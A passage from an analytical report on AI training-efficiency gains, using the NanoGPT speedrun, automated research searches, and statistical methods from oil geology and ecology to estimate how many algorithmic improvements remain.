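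The reconstruction compares designs trained on the same text, so it includes almost none of the gains from better training data. An experiment published in September 2026 measured the effects of data and model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public recipe (the design, optimizer and training settings) and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

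At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) with the 2025 one (OLMo-2) gave a 3.7× gain. Replacing the 2019 data, web pages linked from Reddit, with a heavily filtered collection from 2025 gave a 12.0× gain. On a log scale, the data change accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

These gains seem to overlap too. The experimenters call them mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that fit doesn't guarantee that the savings in compute multiply. When they changed both at once, efficiency grew by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 3.7× and 12.0× gives 44×.

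The experiment has other limits. It represented each year with one recipe and one dataset, and different choices could change the result. The experimenters tuned mainly the learning rate. The benchmarks also favour some kinds of text. Training on the Pile, which is newer and includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, gave much worse scores than training on the 2019 data, perhaps because such text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions.

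The models were also tiny, and the balance could be different for larger ones. Many recipe changes are meant to keep large training runs stable, so small runs gain little from them. Data filtering may matter less for large models.

### Wrong verdicts from small tests

A small test can lead researchers to reject a change that would help at larger scale. The formula for Chinchilla scaling implies that a researcher who compared the two rules at 10¹⁹ operations would have found practically no difference, while ignoring the correction at 10²³ would waste more than six-sevenths of the compute. If the fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer hold for even smaller models, they cross near 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM is better below that point. This adds to the doubts about premise 2, because an early experiment might have led researchers to drop such a change.

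*SMELT* (2026) describes a change that saves more compute as budgets grow, rising from 6.8% to 18.0% across the fitted range. It runs the middle half of a Transformer's layers twice, narrows the layers to offset the extra arithmetic, and adds experts to restore the number of weights. The idea comes from the Universal Transformer, which failed in Google's retest, though the only configurations that helped there also repeated the layers just twice. The difference now seems to be the combination with mixture of experts, which lets a narrower model keep its total number of weights.

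A change that helps in a small test can also help less, or do harm, at larger scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of about 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Models with 15 million weights did better when trained on four of the filtered versions than on the raw text, and seemed likely to do so however long training lasted. With 330 million weights or more, models trained on the raw text eventually did better than those trained on any filtered version. Large models can apparently learn something even from poor text, and strict filtering leaves them repeating the same few documents.

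For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text could overtake one common filter at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 10,000 times the 10²⁶ that Forethought gives for current training runs. Developers can therefore still use the filter for years before the reversal matters. But the 12.0× gain from data at 10¹⁹ operations may well shrink before raw text overtakes the filter.

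It can be hard to tell whether an optimizer's gain really fades with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4× at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient could beat AdamW with large batches, but lost this advantage in larger models.

A gain can also fade with scale because the larger models were trained with poor settings. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) should change as a model grows. With these rules, three new optimizers, including Muon, stayed about 1.4× as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With incorrect rules,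 the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings for model size and trained some models on much more data per parameter. Small errors in loss make such disagreements likely, because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

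These errors also affect the search logs and retests. Autoresearch's log includes a batch-size change that would probably hurt in longer training, and it may also include rejected changes that would help a large model. So the hit rate could be higher at large scale than in small tests. Researchers can reduce both errors by testing each change at several sizes and fitting a curve, but every attempt then requires more compute, which is one reason limited compute might slow a software-driven takeoff.

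### The share from small tricks

In the reconstruction, small changes to components account for about 3% of the log gain since 2012. If their combined effect was 2.7×, as the individual training runs suggest, the share rises to 11%. The share would rise similarly if the gain from these changes grew slightly with scale. The scaling exponent is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the retro one. If that difference is real, the gain from the later changes would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² operations.

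The NanoGPT speedrun's 19-fold speedup suggests that small tricks can add up to more than the 1.3× in the reconstruction. Not all of that speedup was a gain in compute, and the starting recipe was probably far from the best available. But Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of changes, and the contestants combined many more. Even if the full 19× carried over to large models and replaced the 1.3×, it would make up 27% of the log gain. A fair estimate of small tricks' share is therefore between 3% and about a quarter, and probably nearer 3% if many of the speedrun's gains don't transfer.

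Two choices about what to count could raise the share. Counting Chinchilla scaling, a simple correction, adds 12 to 16 percentage points, although its gain was negligible until training runs became large. Data filters are often simple too, and counting them could make the share much higher for benchmark scores, at least in small models.

The contribution of the tricks that inspired the argument is harder to measure. The Transformer uses residual connections and normalization, so the 72% attributed to it includes whatever they contribute, and a deep Transformer might not train at all without them. But even if such tricks are indispensable, it doesn't follow that a collection of similar ones would reproduce the measured gains of the last decade. Most of those gains came from one new architecture, and its advantage grew largely because developers kept training it with more compute.

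## Estimating how much is left from what has been found

By one estimate, training a model as good as GPT-2 takes about 700 times less compute than it did in 2019. In a study of how well AI agents can improve training code, METR (2026) finds this reassuring because it suggests that many more efficiencies remain. But a 700-fold gain, like any hit rate, is compatible with both a nearly exhausted supply and a barely touched one.

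### Two pools with the same hit rate

Suppose that one pool holds 1,000 untested ideas and another holds a million, and that 3% of the ideas in each would work. An agent tests 700 different ideas, chosen at random, from each pool. On average it finds 21 successes in each, which leaves nine good ideas in the small pool and 29,979 in the large one. Karpathy's result of about 20 successes in 700 attempts would fit either pool.

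The expected hit rate stays constant as the small pool empties, because random picks use up good and bad ideas in proportion. After 700 attempts the small pool has 300 ideas left, of which nine are good on average, so the expected rate is still 3%. It stays there until the last idea is tried, then falls to zero without warning. Repeating the whole search many times would give a hint of the pool's size, since the number of successes varies less when each search covers most of the pool (the standard deviation is 2.5 instead of 4.5), but a single search can't reveal that variation.

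The hit rate falls only if researchers test the best ideas first or if successes make each other redundant. Redundancy can lower the rate after very few finds. If ten tricks all fix the same instability, then once researchers adopt one, the other nine no longer help, and the remaining supply shrinks even though nobody has tested them.

If the rate of discovery falls because the best ideas were found first, how fast it falls is some evidence of how many ideas are left. Oil geologists built a forecasting method on this principle.

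### Large oil fields come first

Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues (1980), in *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions*, modelled the discovery of oil fields in the Denver basin, which lies in Colorado and Wyoming. For fields of a given size, the fraction that companies have found is

*f* = 1 − (1 − *A*/*B*)^*c*

*B* is the area where companies are willing to drill. *A* is the part of it that existing wells have searched for fields of that size. The efficiency *c* measures how much better the drilling is than random drilling, for which *c* is 1.

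If 100 fields are scattered over 10,000 square miles, random drilling finds an average of ten in every 1,000 square miles searched. With an efficiency of 2.5, the first 1,000 square miles yield an average of 23.2 fields, the fifth 10.2 and the last only 0.3. Drew and colleagues estimated *B* and *c* from the record of wells and discoveries through 1955, and the model then accurately predicted the sizes of the fields found from 1956 to 1974.

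They improved on a 1958 model by Arps and Roberts, who had used one efficiency for all field sizes and chosen both it and the boundaries of the region by judgement. Separate efficiencies matter because big fields are easier to hit. In the Denver basin, fields in the largest size class covered 4.3 square miles on average, and those in the smallest covered 0.34. Drilling enough random wells to find 90% of the largest fields would find only about 17% of the smallest. So the fields that remain after a period of drilling are mostly small, and there may be a lot of them.

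Something similar probably happens with training tricks. A large gain is visible after a single noisy run, while confirming a gain of 0.2% takes many runs. So even an agent that had no idea which changes were promising would tend to identify the big ones first. The batch-size change that came first in two of the autoresearch logs fits this pattern.

The method is hard to apply to AI research, though, because researchers don't know what share of possible ideas they have tested. When drilling is random, the discovery rate is flat and doesn't by itself show how much is left, but a geologist who knows that companies have searched a third of the area can estimate the total by multiplying their finds by three. AI researchers would have to choose *B* by judgement, as Arps and Roberts did, and the estimate of what is left would mostly reflect that choice.

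Even the geologists' *B* changed over time. The area grew quickly while companies drilled the first 9,000 wells, up to 1957, and grew very little during the next 8,300. It expanded again after the Union Pacific Railroad opened about 4,400 square miles of almost unexplored land in 1969. Nobody could have predicted that decision from past drilling. A new idea in AI can similarly make other improvements possible. For example, mixture of experts seems to have made it worthwhile to run some of a Transformer's layers twice, which had mostly failed before.

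### Counting repeated finds

Another group of methods needs no map, only a record of how often people find the same thing. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considers a biologist who catches *N* animals at random and finds *n*₁ species represented by exactly one animal. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

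*n*₁/*N*

Good credits the idea to Alan Turing. It works for the following reason. Suppose a species makes up a share *p* of the animal population. The chance that it is absent from the first *N* catches and appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that it appears exactly once in *N* + 1 catches is (*N* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)^*N*, which is *N* + 1 times as large. Adding these chances up over all species shows that the chance that the next catch is a new species equals the expected number of species seen exactly once in *N* + 1 catches, divided by *N* + 1. The observed *n*₁/*N* is a good approximation if *n*₁ is large.

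Suppose that independent teams report 100 discoveries of working tricks. The reports cover 60 different tricks, 40 of which appear only once. The chance that the next discovery is new is then about 40%. That probability doesn't determine how many tricks are left. There could be 80 undiscovered tricks that each have a 0.5% chance of being the next find, or 4,000 that each have a 0.01% chance. Good mostly doesn't try to estimate the number of unseen species.

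*The number of new species covered when a sample is increased* takes up the related problem of a second sample λ times as large as the first. The expected number of new species is approximately

λ*n*₁ − λ²*n*₂ + λ³*n*₃ − …

where *n*₂ is the number of species seen twice, and so on. If *n*₂ is 10 and *n*₃ is 4 in the example, another 100 discoveries should add roughly 30 new tricks. For a second sample 14 times as large, the first three terms are 560, −1,960 and 10,976, and the sum is useless. Going from 700 attempts to 10,000 more is an extrapolation of this size.

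Published research also breaks the assumption of random sampling. Journals select for new results, and a speedrun accepts a trick only once. As a result, nearly every trick appears only once in the record, so *n*₁ is close to *N* and the formula gives nearly 100% however few tricks are left. Prime Intellect's 153 separate searches would suit the method better, because someone could count how many searches found each trick. But the result would apply only to further searches by similar AI models, since a searcher with different habits samples a different population.

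Ecologists estimate the number of unseen animals by capture–recapture, which compares two samples. Suppose two teams each find 20 algorithmic tricks, and five of these were found by both. The second team found a quarter of the first team's tricks, so it presumably found a quarter of all tricks, and the total is 20 × 20/5 = 80. The teams have found 35 different tricks between them, leaving an estimated 45.

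The method is accurate only if the teams search independently, every trick is equally easy to find, and the set of tricks stays fixed. Research teams read the same papers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Differences in difficulty also make it too low, sometimes by a large factor. Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of finding each of 20 easy tricks and a 1% chance of finding each of 1,000 hard ones. Each team finds 20 on average, ten of each kind, and they share about five, nearly all easy. The method gives a total of about 80, when there are 1,020.

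The estimate will instead be too high if one team works on optimizers and the other on data, because they will find few of the same tricks. New ideas that arrive between the two searches also reduce the overlap.

It can be difficult to decide whether two tricks are the same. METR started Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately from the same NanoGPT speedrun record. Of the main changes METR lists, four by Opus 4.8 and five by GPT-5.5 saved time. Both models continued training past the end of the planned schedule, but they handled one optimizer setting differently. If this counts as one shared trick, capture–recapture gives a total of 4 × 5/1 = 20, but if it counts as two, the estimate is infinite because nothing overlaps.

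### Heavy tails

All these methods count finds. The total gain from those finds is harder to predict when gains are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare finds are large enough to make up much of the total.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied how a company should test new ideas when it has a limited number of users. It can run a few large, precise tests or many small, rough ones. If the effects of ideas have thin tails, a small test is nearly useless because noise hides any plausible effect, so the result wouldn't change the company's decision. The company should then test a few ideas well. If the tails are heavy enough, most of the value comes from a few huge effects that even a small test can detect, so the company should test as many ideas as possible.

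According to the working paper *A/B Testing* (2018), the dividing line is whether the distribution of effects has a finite third moment (the average of the cubed effect). Azevedo and colleagues analysed about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, each typically involving some 20 million users. The tail was so heavy that even the variance appeared infinite, and they concluded that Bing's tests were too large. Dropping the preliminary screening of ideas would allow 20% more tests, and profits would rise almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested.

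This argument depends on errors that average out, so it may not justify autoresearch's five-minute runs. A small sample of Bing users gives a noisy but unbiased measure of the effect on all users, whereas results from a small model can be wrong for a large one no matter how many times the agent repeats the run. Azevedo and colleagues also assume that gains add up, but the gains from training tricks often overlap.

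Whether AI improvements have heavy tails depends on how widely researchers search. A single new architecture accounts for most of the reconstructed gain since 2012, but the tail looks much thinner within the speedrun. METR reports that no record since January 2025 has cut training time by more than 8%, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that the vast majority of records in the contest's medium-sized track were modest improvements.

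When gains are heavy-tailed, a search log can give a very misleading estimate of what is left. Suppose that each automated attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a trick that doubles efficiency. That would add 0.00007 to the expected yield per attempt, on top of the 0.00016 from Karpathy's run. A series of 700 attempts would miss the trick 93% of the time. If one of them did find it, the measured yield would be about seven times Karpathy's, and extrapolating from it would greatly overestimate what is left.

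A complete log would at least allow better estimates of the ordinary gains. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to using the results of many experiments to improve the estimate for each one. Using this method in autoresearch would reduce the winner's curse, but it would require the measured effects of failures as well as successes.

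### Ten thousand more attempts

Karpathy's 700 attempts brought a total gain of 0.115, measured as a natural logarithm. Suppose that the agent makes 10,000 more. If the yield per attempt stays constant, the further gain is

0.115 × 10,000/700 ≈ 1.65

and training becomes e^1.65 ≈ 5.2 times as fast. If the yield halves every 700 attempts, the next 700 bring a gain of 0.058, the 700 after that bring 0.029, and so on. Even an endless series of attempts adds up to only another 0.115, or about 12%.

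| Yield per attempt | Speedup from 10,000 more attempts | Speedup from everything left |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.2× | No limit |
| Halves every 7,000 attempts | 2.7× | 5.0× |
| Halves every 700 attempts | 1.12× | 1.12× |

All three rows start from the same 20 successes in 700 attempts. The yield would also halve if the hit rate stayed at 3% throughout but later successes were half as large.

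We probably can't tell which row is right from the log of the first 700 attempts. If the yield was halving over that period because successes were getting rarer, about 12 of the 20 successes should fall in the first half and eight in the second. With a constant yield, the expected split is ten and ten, but chance alone moves it by about two in either direction.

Prime Intellect ran a longer search in May 2026, using about 14,000 hours of H200 time for roughly 10,000 runs. The search reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 1.10 from the best public record at the start, or 1.19 from the standard method. Both figures are much closer to 1.12 than to 5.2. But the search was narrower than Karpathy's, and many of its runs repeated the same change, so 10,000 less restricted attempts would probably have achieved more.

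METR let six AI models change the whole training recipe, giving each a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. They started from the 78th speedrun record, which took 85.56 seconds. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, close to the number of attempts in Karpathy's run, and ended with a gain of about 1%. It gained about a tenth as much per attempt as Karpathy's run did. Even if that rate never declined, 10,000 attempts would add only about 17%.

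The two searches started from very different code, since contestants had already improved the speedrun recipe 77 times, whereas nanochat was mainly one person's project. GPT-5.5 also spent many of its variants on small adjustments to the same few settings, and the speedrun's maintainer judged that only about half of its gain came from changes worth merging. Still, the comparison suggests that a yield measured on lightly optimized code can fall tenfold on code that people have worked on for two years. The 5.2× projection is best treated as a ceiling for this kind of search, unless a rare large find turns up.

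### Depletion in the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun provides a longer history of how well a supply of improvements lasts. Most recently, Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system for AI research had cut the record time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

| Period | Record at start and end | Doublings of speed | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 3 min | 3.9 | 0.49 |
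| January to July 2025 | About 3 min | About 0 | About 0 |
| July to October 2025 | 180 s to 140 s | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 140 s to 85.6 s | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| March to June 2026 | 85.6 s to 77.3 s | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The records measure time, but *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all of the gains came from doing less arithmetic. More efficient use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, so the records are a fair guide to compute-equivalent gains at this small scale.

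The contest's record time has more than halved since June 2025, when a pause could easily have led an observer to conclude that contestants had run out of ideas. The pause began around the time the contest's organizer left for OpenAI, so it may have reflected a shortage of people more than of ideas.

The drop from the first period to the later ones is more persistent, and the origin of the ideas explains much of it. In its earlier analysis of the contest, METR classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Of the first 20, only the Muon optimizer was a new invention, while the others mostly imported or adapted already published methods. From January 2025 to March 2026, a third of the records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas brought a speedup of 6.7×, adapted ones 3.0× and invented ones 1.6×, so inventions account for only about 14% of the total speedup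 on a log scale.

The contest thus drew on two kinds of tricks. Some were already known but missing from the starting code, and contestants used up many of these within months. Nobody had yet thought of the others, and the first 15-fold speedup is poor evidence about how many of those exist.

To tell whether new tricks are getting harder to find, we need to know how much work each record took. METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the accompanying discussion, then scaled those estimates up to match the interviews. By this method, each 1% improvement since January 2025 took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Before then, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, not counting the work of the researchers who invented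 the methods.

The surprising finding is that the cost stayed at about $2,500 while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR expresses this with a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *R* × *A*^(−β)

*A* is efficiency, *R* is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the research effort needed for the next 1% improvement by 2^β, so that effort would double if β were 1. It hardly changed over one doubling, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

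The estimate is also fragile within that range. If the true effort required had risen by half, β would be about 0.6, and the increase might not show up in the data. The AI model's estimates of effort agreed only weakly with the contestants' own. For one record, it estimated about seven hours while the contestant reported 40, because much of the work had gone into reading and experiments that left little trace in the code.

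The denominator problem also arises here, because the contestants said most of their time went into ideas that failed, but the AI model had access to little beyond the change that worked. METR instructed it to allow for dead ends, so its estimates relied on a guess at how many there were. If contestants now try twice as many ideas for each success as they did in early 2025, estimates based on successful code could easily fail to reflect the increase.

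The interviews offer better evidence, though only from two people. Neither contestant thought finding an improvement had become quicker with experience. Their tools and intuition had improved, but the remaining ideas had become scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If they are right, the supply is being depleted, but this doesn't show up in the time taken to find each improvement because the searchers are getting better.

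Over about three days at Christmas, a contestant tried roughly 30 ideas, and the one that worked, paired-head attention, cut training time by 3.1%. That hit rate is almost the same as in Karpathy's automated run, but the average gain per attempt was about six times as large. METR asked about this episode because it had produced a record, so a typical three days of work would look worse. Even so, the comparison shows that a hit rate of about 3% is a poor guide to how much a search will gain.

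According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, it is entirely possible that training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before levelling off, especially if researchers make larger changes to the architecture. That may be right, but the contest's record shows only that the supply of improvements was not nearly gone in early 2025.

### When one searcher runs out

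A falling yield can also mean that a particular searcher has found most of what it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A human picks more slowly and can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

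Here λ is the share within the robot's reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on human and robot picking, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on the robot shrinks only the part of the expression that covers the low branches.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, the robot can reach 30 of them, and it has picked 29. Its yield has fallen almost to zero. A forecaster who fitted a curve to that decline would conclude that one apple remained, when there are actually 71. Likewise, the 12% in the pessimistic projection would be what that agent could still find, and the total remaining supply could be much larger.

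Prime Intellect's searches show both that gains shrink as a search goes on and that a better searcher can find more. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 cut the number of training steps from 3,290 to 3,010 in its first 24 hours, and to 2,726 by the end of its 8.7-day search. On a log scale, the average daily gain after the first day was about a seventh of the first day's gain. But the final result was well below the 2,930 steps that older models had reached in May after about 10,000 runs, so those models had run short of improvements they could find while many were still available.

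Part of the newer model's advantage may come from recalling known results. When METR started agents from a speedrun record of November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. Fable 5 may similarly have learned about some of the May results in training. METR's main experiment avoided this problem, because none of the models showed knowledge of records after the 78th. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 found a gain of about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up on retesting. The newer models evidently found improvements that the older ones could not.

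Cunningham and Shetty expect progress from autonomous agents to come in jumps, as each new generation quickly finds the improvements that its predecessors couldn't reach. They also point out that running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. Their model assumes a fixed number of possible improvements, but they acknowledge that human discoveries can create new opportunities for agents.

It also assumes that humans can find everything an agent can, given enough time. But agents sometimes notice cheap improvements that people overlook. One of the four speedrun records that METR credits to AI came from a system called Station, which found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings. Human contestants had missed the bug for months while they worked on much harder ideas.

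## What failed attempts imply for algorithmic overhang

The bug that Station found had been in the speedrun's code for months, where anyone could have noticed it. The argument from late tricks assumes that ReLU, residual connections and the other tricks could similarly have been found years earlier. The papers that introduced them only partly support this. Some would probably have helped decades earlier, but others solved problems that researchers had only just run into.

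### How late the tricks were

By 1989, researchers were training small networks with gradient descent, so they could have tried ReLU or better starting weights then. But *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) reports that nobody appears to have successfully trained a deep network, meaning one with many layers, before 2006.

The successful 2006 method trained one layer at a time on a substitute task, then adjusted all the layers together. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) recount the later progress in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*. In 2010, Martens trained deep networks without the layer-by-layer stage by using Hessian-free optimization, a more complicated method that accounts for how the gradient changes as the weights change. Glorot and Bengio investigated why plain gradient descent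 did so badly, and by 2011 other researchers had used their starting weights to beat the 2006 results on an 11-layer network. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that ReLU networks could reach their best performance on large labelled datasets without any preliminary training stage.

Karpathy rebuilt a neural network from 1989 and cut its errors by 60% using later techniques, according to PulseAugur's *Karpathy revisits 1989 neural net, cuts errors with modern AI techniques*. His changes included a different measure of error, the AdamW optimizer and shifted copies of the training images. This was a rough test of whether later techniques would have helped on an old problem, and it supports premise 2, at least for those techniques. But Karpathy knew which changes to make, while someone in 1989 would have had to pick them out from many other ideas that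 sounded just as good.

Residual connections are a weaker example of neglect. Connections that skip layers are old, but the problem they solved in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) was hard to see until better starting weights and normalization allowed very deep networks to train at all. Researchers then found that adding layers could make a network worse, even on its own training data. This was odd because the extra layers could simply have copied their input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the test images and a 34-layer network 28.54%. Residual connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%.

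Another team had nearly the same idea seven months earlier. In *Highway Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) trained networks with hundreds of layers by adding skip connections with learned gates, which control how much information passes through. Kaiming He and colleagues removed the gates. That two teams reached such similar solutions within a year suggests that researchers were searching this area quite well.

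The Chinchilla correction took about two years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the original mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs instead of from finished runs. To find the better rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their 70-billion-weight Chinchilla then clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

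The rule is simple, at roughly 20 tokens per weight, but the experiment behind it took a lot of compute. The statistical approach was much older. A Hugging Face post describes a 1993 paper that used power laws to predict a model's performance on a large dataset. But the correction brings no gain at 10¹⁹ operations, so finding it in 1993 would not have helped anyone for decades.

| Trick | Earliest plausible date | Shown to work | Rival approaches |
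|---|---|---|---|
| Better starting weights | 1989 | 2010 | Layer-by-layer training, Hessian-free optimization |
| ReLU | 1989 | 2011 | Layer-by-layer training |
| Residual connections | About 2010 | 2015 | Gated connections, extra classifiers partway through the network |
| Chinchilla correction | 2020 | 2022 | Bigger models trained on about the same amount of data |

The earliest dates are judgements, and 1989 is on the early side for ReLU because its best results needed large labelled datasets. The two longest delays fall mostly in years when few people were looking. Sutskever and colleagues say that deep networks attracted renewed attention only after the 2006 result. A poor search could reasonably explain why nobody found some tricks between 1989 and 2006, but it is a much less convincing explanation for anything still missing today, when far more people are searching.

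### Five finds in 10 attempts, or in 500

Together, the papers on deep networks mention about ten remedies for training problems: layer-by-layer training, Hessian-free optimization, better starting weights, momentum, ReLU, normalization, extra classifiers, a way of centring the signals between layers, gated connections and residual connections. Developers still use about five of these in some form. (The five are starting weights, momentum, ReLU and its relatives, normalization and residual connections.)

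Finding five improvements in ten attempts would be an excellent hit rate. But researchers rarely mention the ideas that did nothing, so the five could easily have come from 500 attempts.

To see how much this matters, suppose that before looking at any evidence, someone considers every hit rate *p* between 0 and 100% equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the probability of each value of *p* is proportional to *p*^*s*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−*s*), and the average works out to

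expected hit rate = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

| Record so far | Expected hit rate | Expected finds in the next 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 finds in 10 attempts | 6/12 = 50% | 50, give or take 15 |
| 5 finds in 500 attempts | 6/502 = 1.2% | 1.2, give or take 1.2 |

Given the longer record, the next 100 attempts have about a one in three chance of finding nothing. Both forecasts assume that future attempts resemble past ones and that the good ideas don't run out.

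The uniform prior is optimistic, since it implies 50 finds in 100 attempts before anyone has tried anything. A prior with a mean success rate of 5% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19) gives 20 finds instead of 50 after the short record, but still gives about 1.2 after the long one. The choice of prior therefore matters a lot when the record has only ten attempts, and hardly at all when it is a complete log of 500.

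Someone who knows about the five finds but not the number of attempts is worse off still. If they give each record a 50% chance, their average forecast is about 26 finds, which is unlikely under both records.

### Counting the failures twice

These forecasts cover the next 100 attempts. A forecast for the next ten years can be quite different, because the two records also imply different numbers of attempts per year. If each took ten years to build up, then:

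finds per year = attempts per year × hit rate

Short record: 1 × 5/10 = 0.5

Long record: 50 × 5/500 = 0.5

Researchers found one trick every two years in both cases. If they double their effort and nothing runs out, they will find about one a year in either case. The number of failures doesn't change this estimate, because the observed rate already includes the time and money that went into them. Someone who starts from that rate and then lowers it because 99% of attempts fail is counting the failures twice.

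This is a serious objection to using the denominator problem as a general argument against fast progress. For example, a projection based on the hours that METR's speedrun contestants reported already includes the time they spent on failed ideas.

Estimates of the returns to software R&D usually compare software progress with research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates that measure labour by the number of people who published in a field. A researcher who published one success and tried 30 other things still counts as one researcher, but someone who published nothing because nothing worked isn't counted. Leaving such people out biases the estimate only if their share of the field changes over time.

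The total number of past attempts, including failures, still matters when a forecast starts from a planned number of attempts, such as a company's plan to run 100,000 automated experiments a year. The company can't forecast from an observed rate of progress because nobody has run a lab like this before.

The success rate also matters when the cost of an attempt changes. Suppose that finding an improvement has cost $60,000 on average, including failed attempts, and that an automated attempt costs $100 and is as likely to succeed as earlier attempts were. If one attempt in ten succeeds, finding an improvement now costs $1,000, one-sixtieth of what it did before. If one in 600 succeeds, it still costs $60,000. The historical cost per improvement is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from that cost alone how much automation will save.

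Finally, it matters when someone judges the supply from a list of famous successes, as the five premises do. The list contains neither the number of attempts nor the effort behind them, so nothing cancels out. With the missing attempts added, the premises would read roughly as follows:

1. Several simple tricks brought large gains, though finding a simple rule sometimes took an expensive experiment.
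2. Researchers could have tried some of them much earlier, and others only a few years earlier.
3. Few people were searching before 2006 and many were afterwards, but nobody knows how many attempts they made.
4. So the list doesn't show how many such tricks remain.
5. A faster searcher would find them at a speed that depends on the yield per attempt and the cost of each attempt.

### Good ideas among the failures

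Some failed attempts were good ideas that researchers tested under the wrong conditions. Counting every failure as a bad idea, as this report has so far, can make the remaining supply of improvements look too small, which is the opposite of the bias that famous successes can introduce.

Momentum is the clearest case. This is the remedy for tiny gradients that takes larger steps when the gradients keep pointing the same way, and Polyak proposed it in 1964. In Sutskever and colleagues' notation, each training step updates a velocity *v* and then adds it to the weights *w*:

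*v* ← μ*v* − ε × gradient

*w* ← *w* + *v*

Here ε is the learning rate and μ is a number below 1. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their original size, which is 10 times for μ = 0.9 and 100 times for μ = 0.99.

Researchers gave momentum a lot of attention in the 1990s and then mostly lost interest. Theory suggested that it wouldn't help for long when the gradients were noisy, as they are when each step uses only a few examples, and experiments agreed. For a well-behaved class of problems, the error after *T* steps shrinks like this, leaving out constant factors:

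Ordinary gradient descent: *L*/*T* + σ/√*T*

A method related to momentum: *L*/*T*² + σ/√*T*

*L* measures how sharply the gradient can change, and σ measures the noise. If *L* is 1,000 and σ is 1, then after 100 steps the first expression gives 10.1 and the second gives 0.2, a large advantage. After 100 million steps they give 0.00011 and 0.00010, which are almost the same. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the end of training, where momentum is nearly useless, but in deep networks most of the useful progress comes earlier.

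Sutskever and colleagues tested momentum on networks of 7 to 11 layers that compress and then reconstruct images. They used carefully chosen starting weights and Nesterov's 1983 variant of momentum. The table gives the error on the training images.

| Images | No momentum | μ up to 0.9 | Best μ | Hessian-free optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| Digits | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
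| Faces | 36.4 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

In networks with ordinary sigmoids, the best setting cut the error by a factor of 3 to 6.5, almost matching the far more complicated Hessian-free method. But the best values of μ were 0.99 or higher, and someone who stopped at 0.9 would have missed a good part of the gain.

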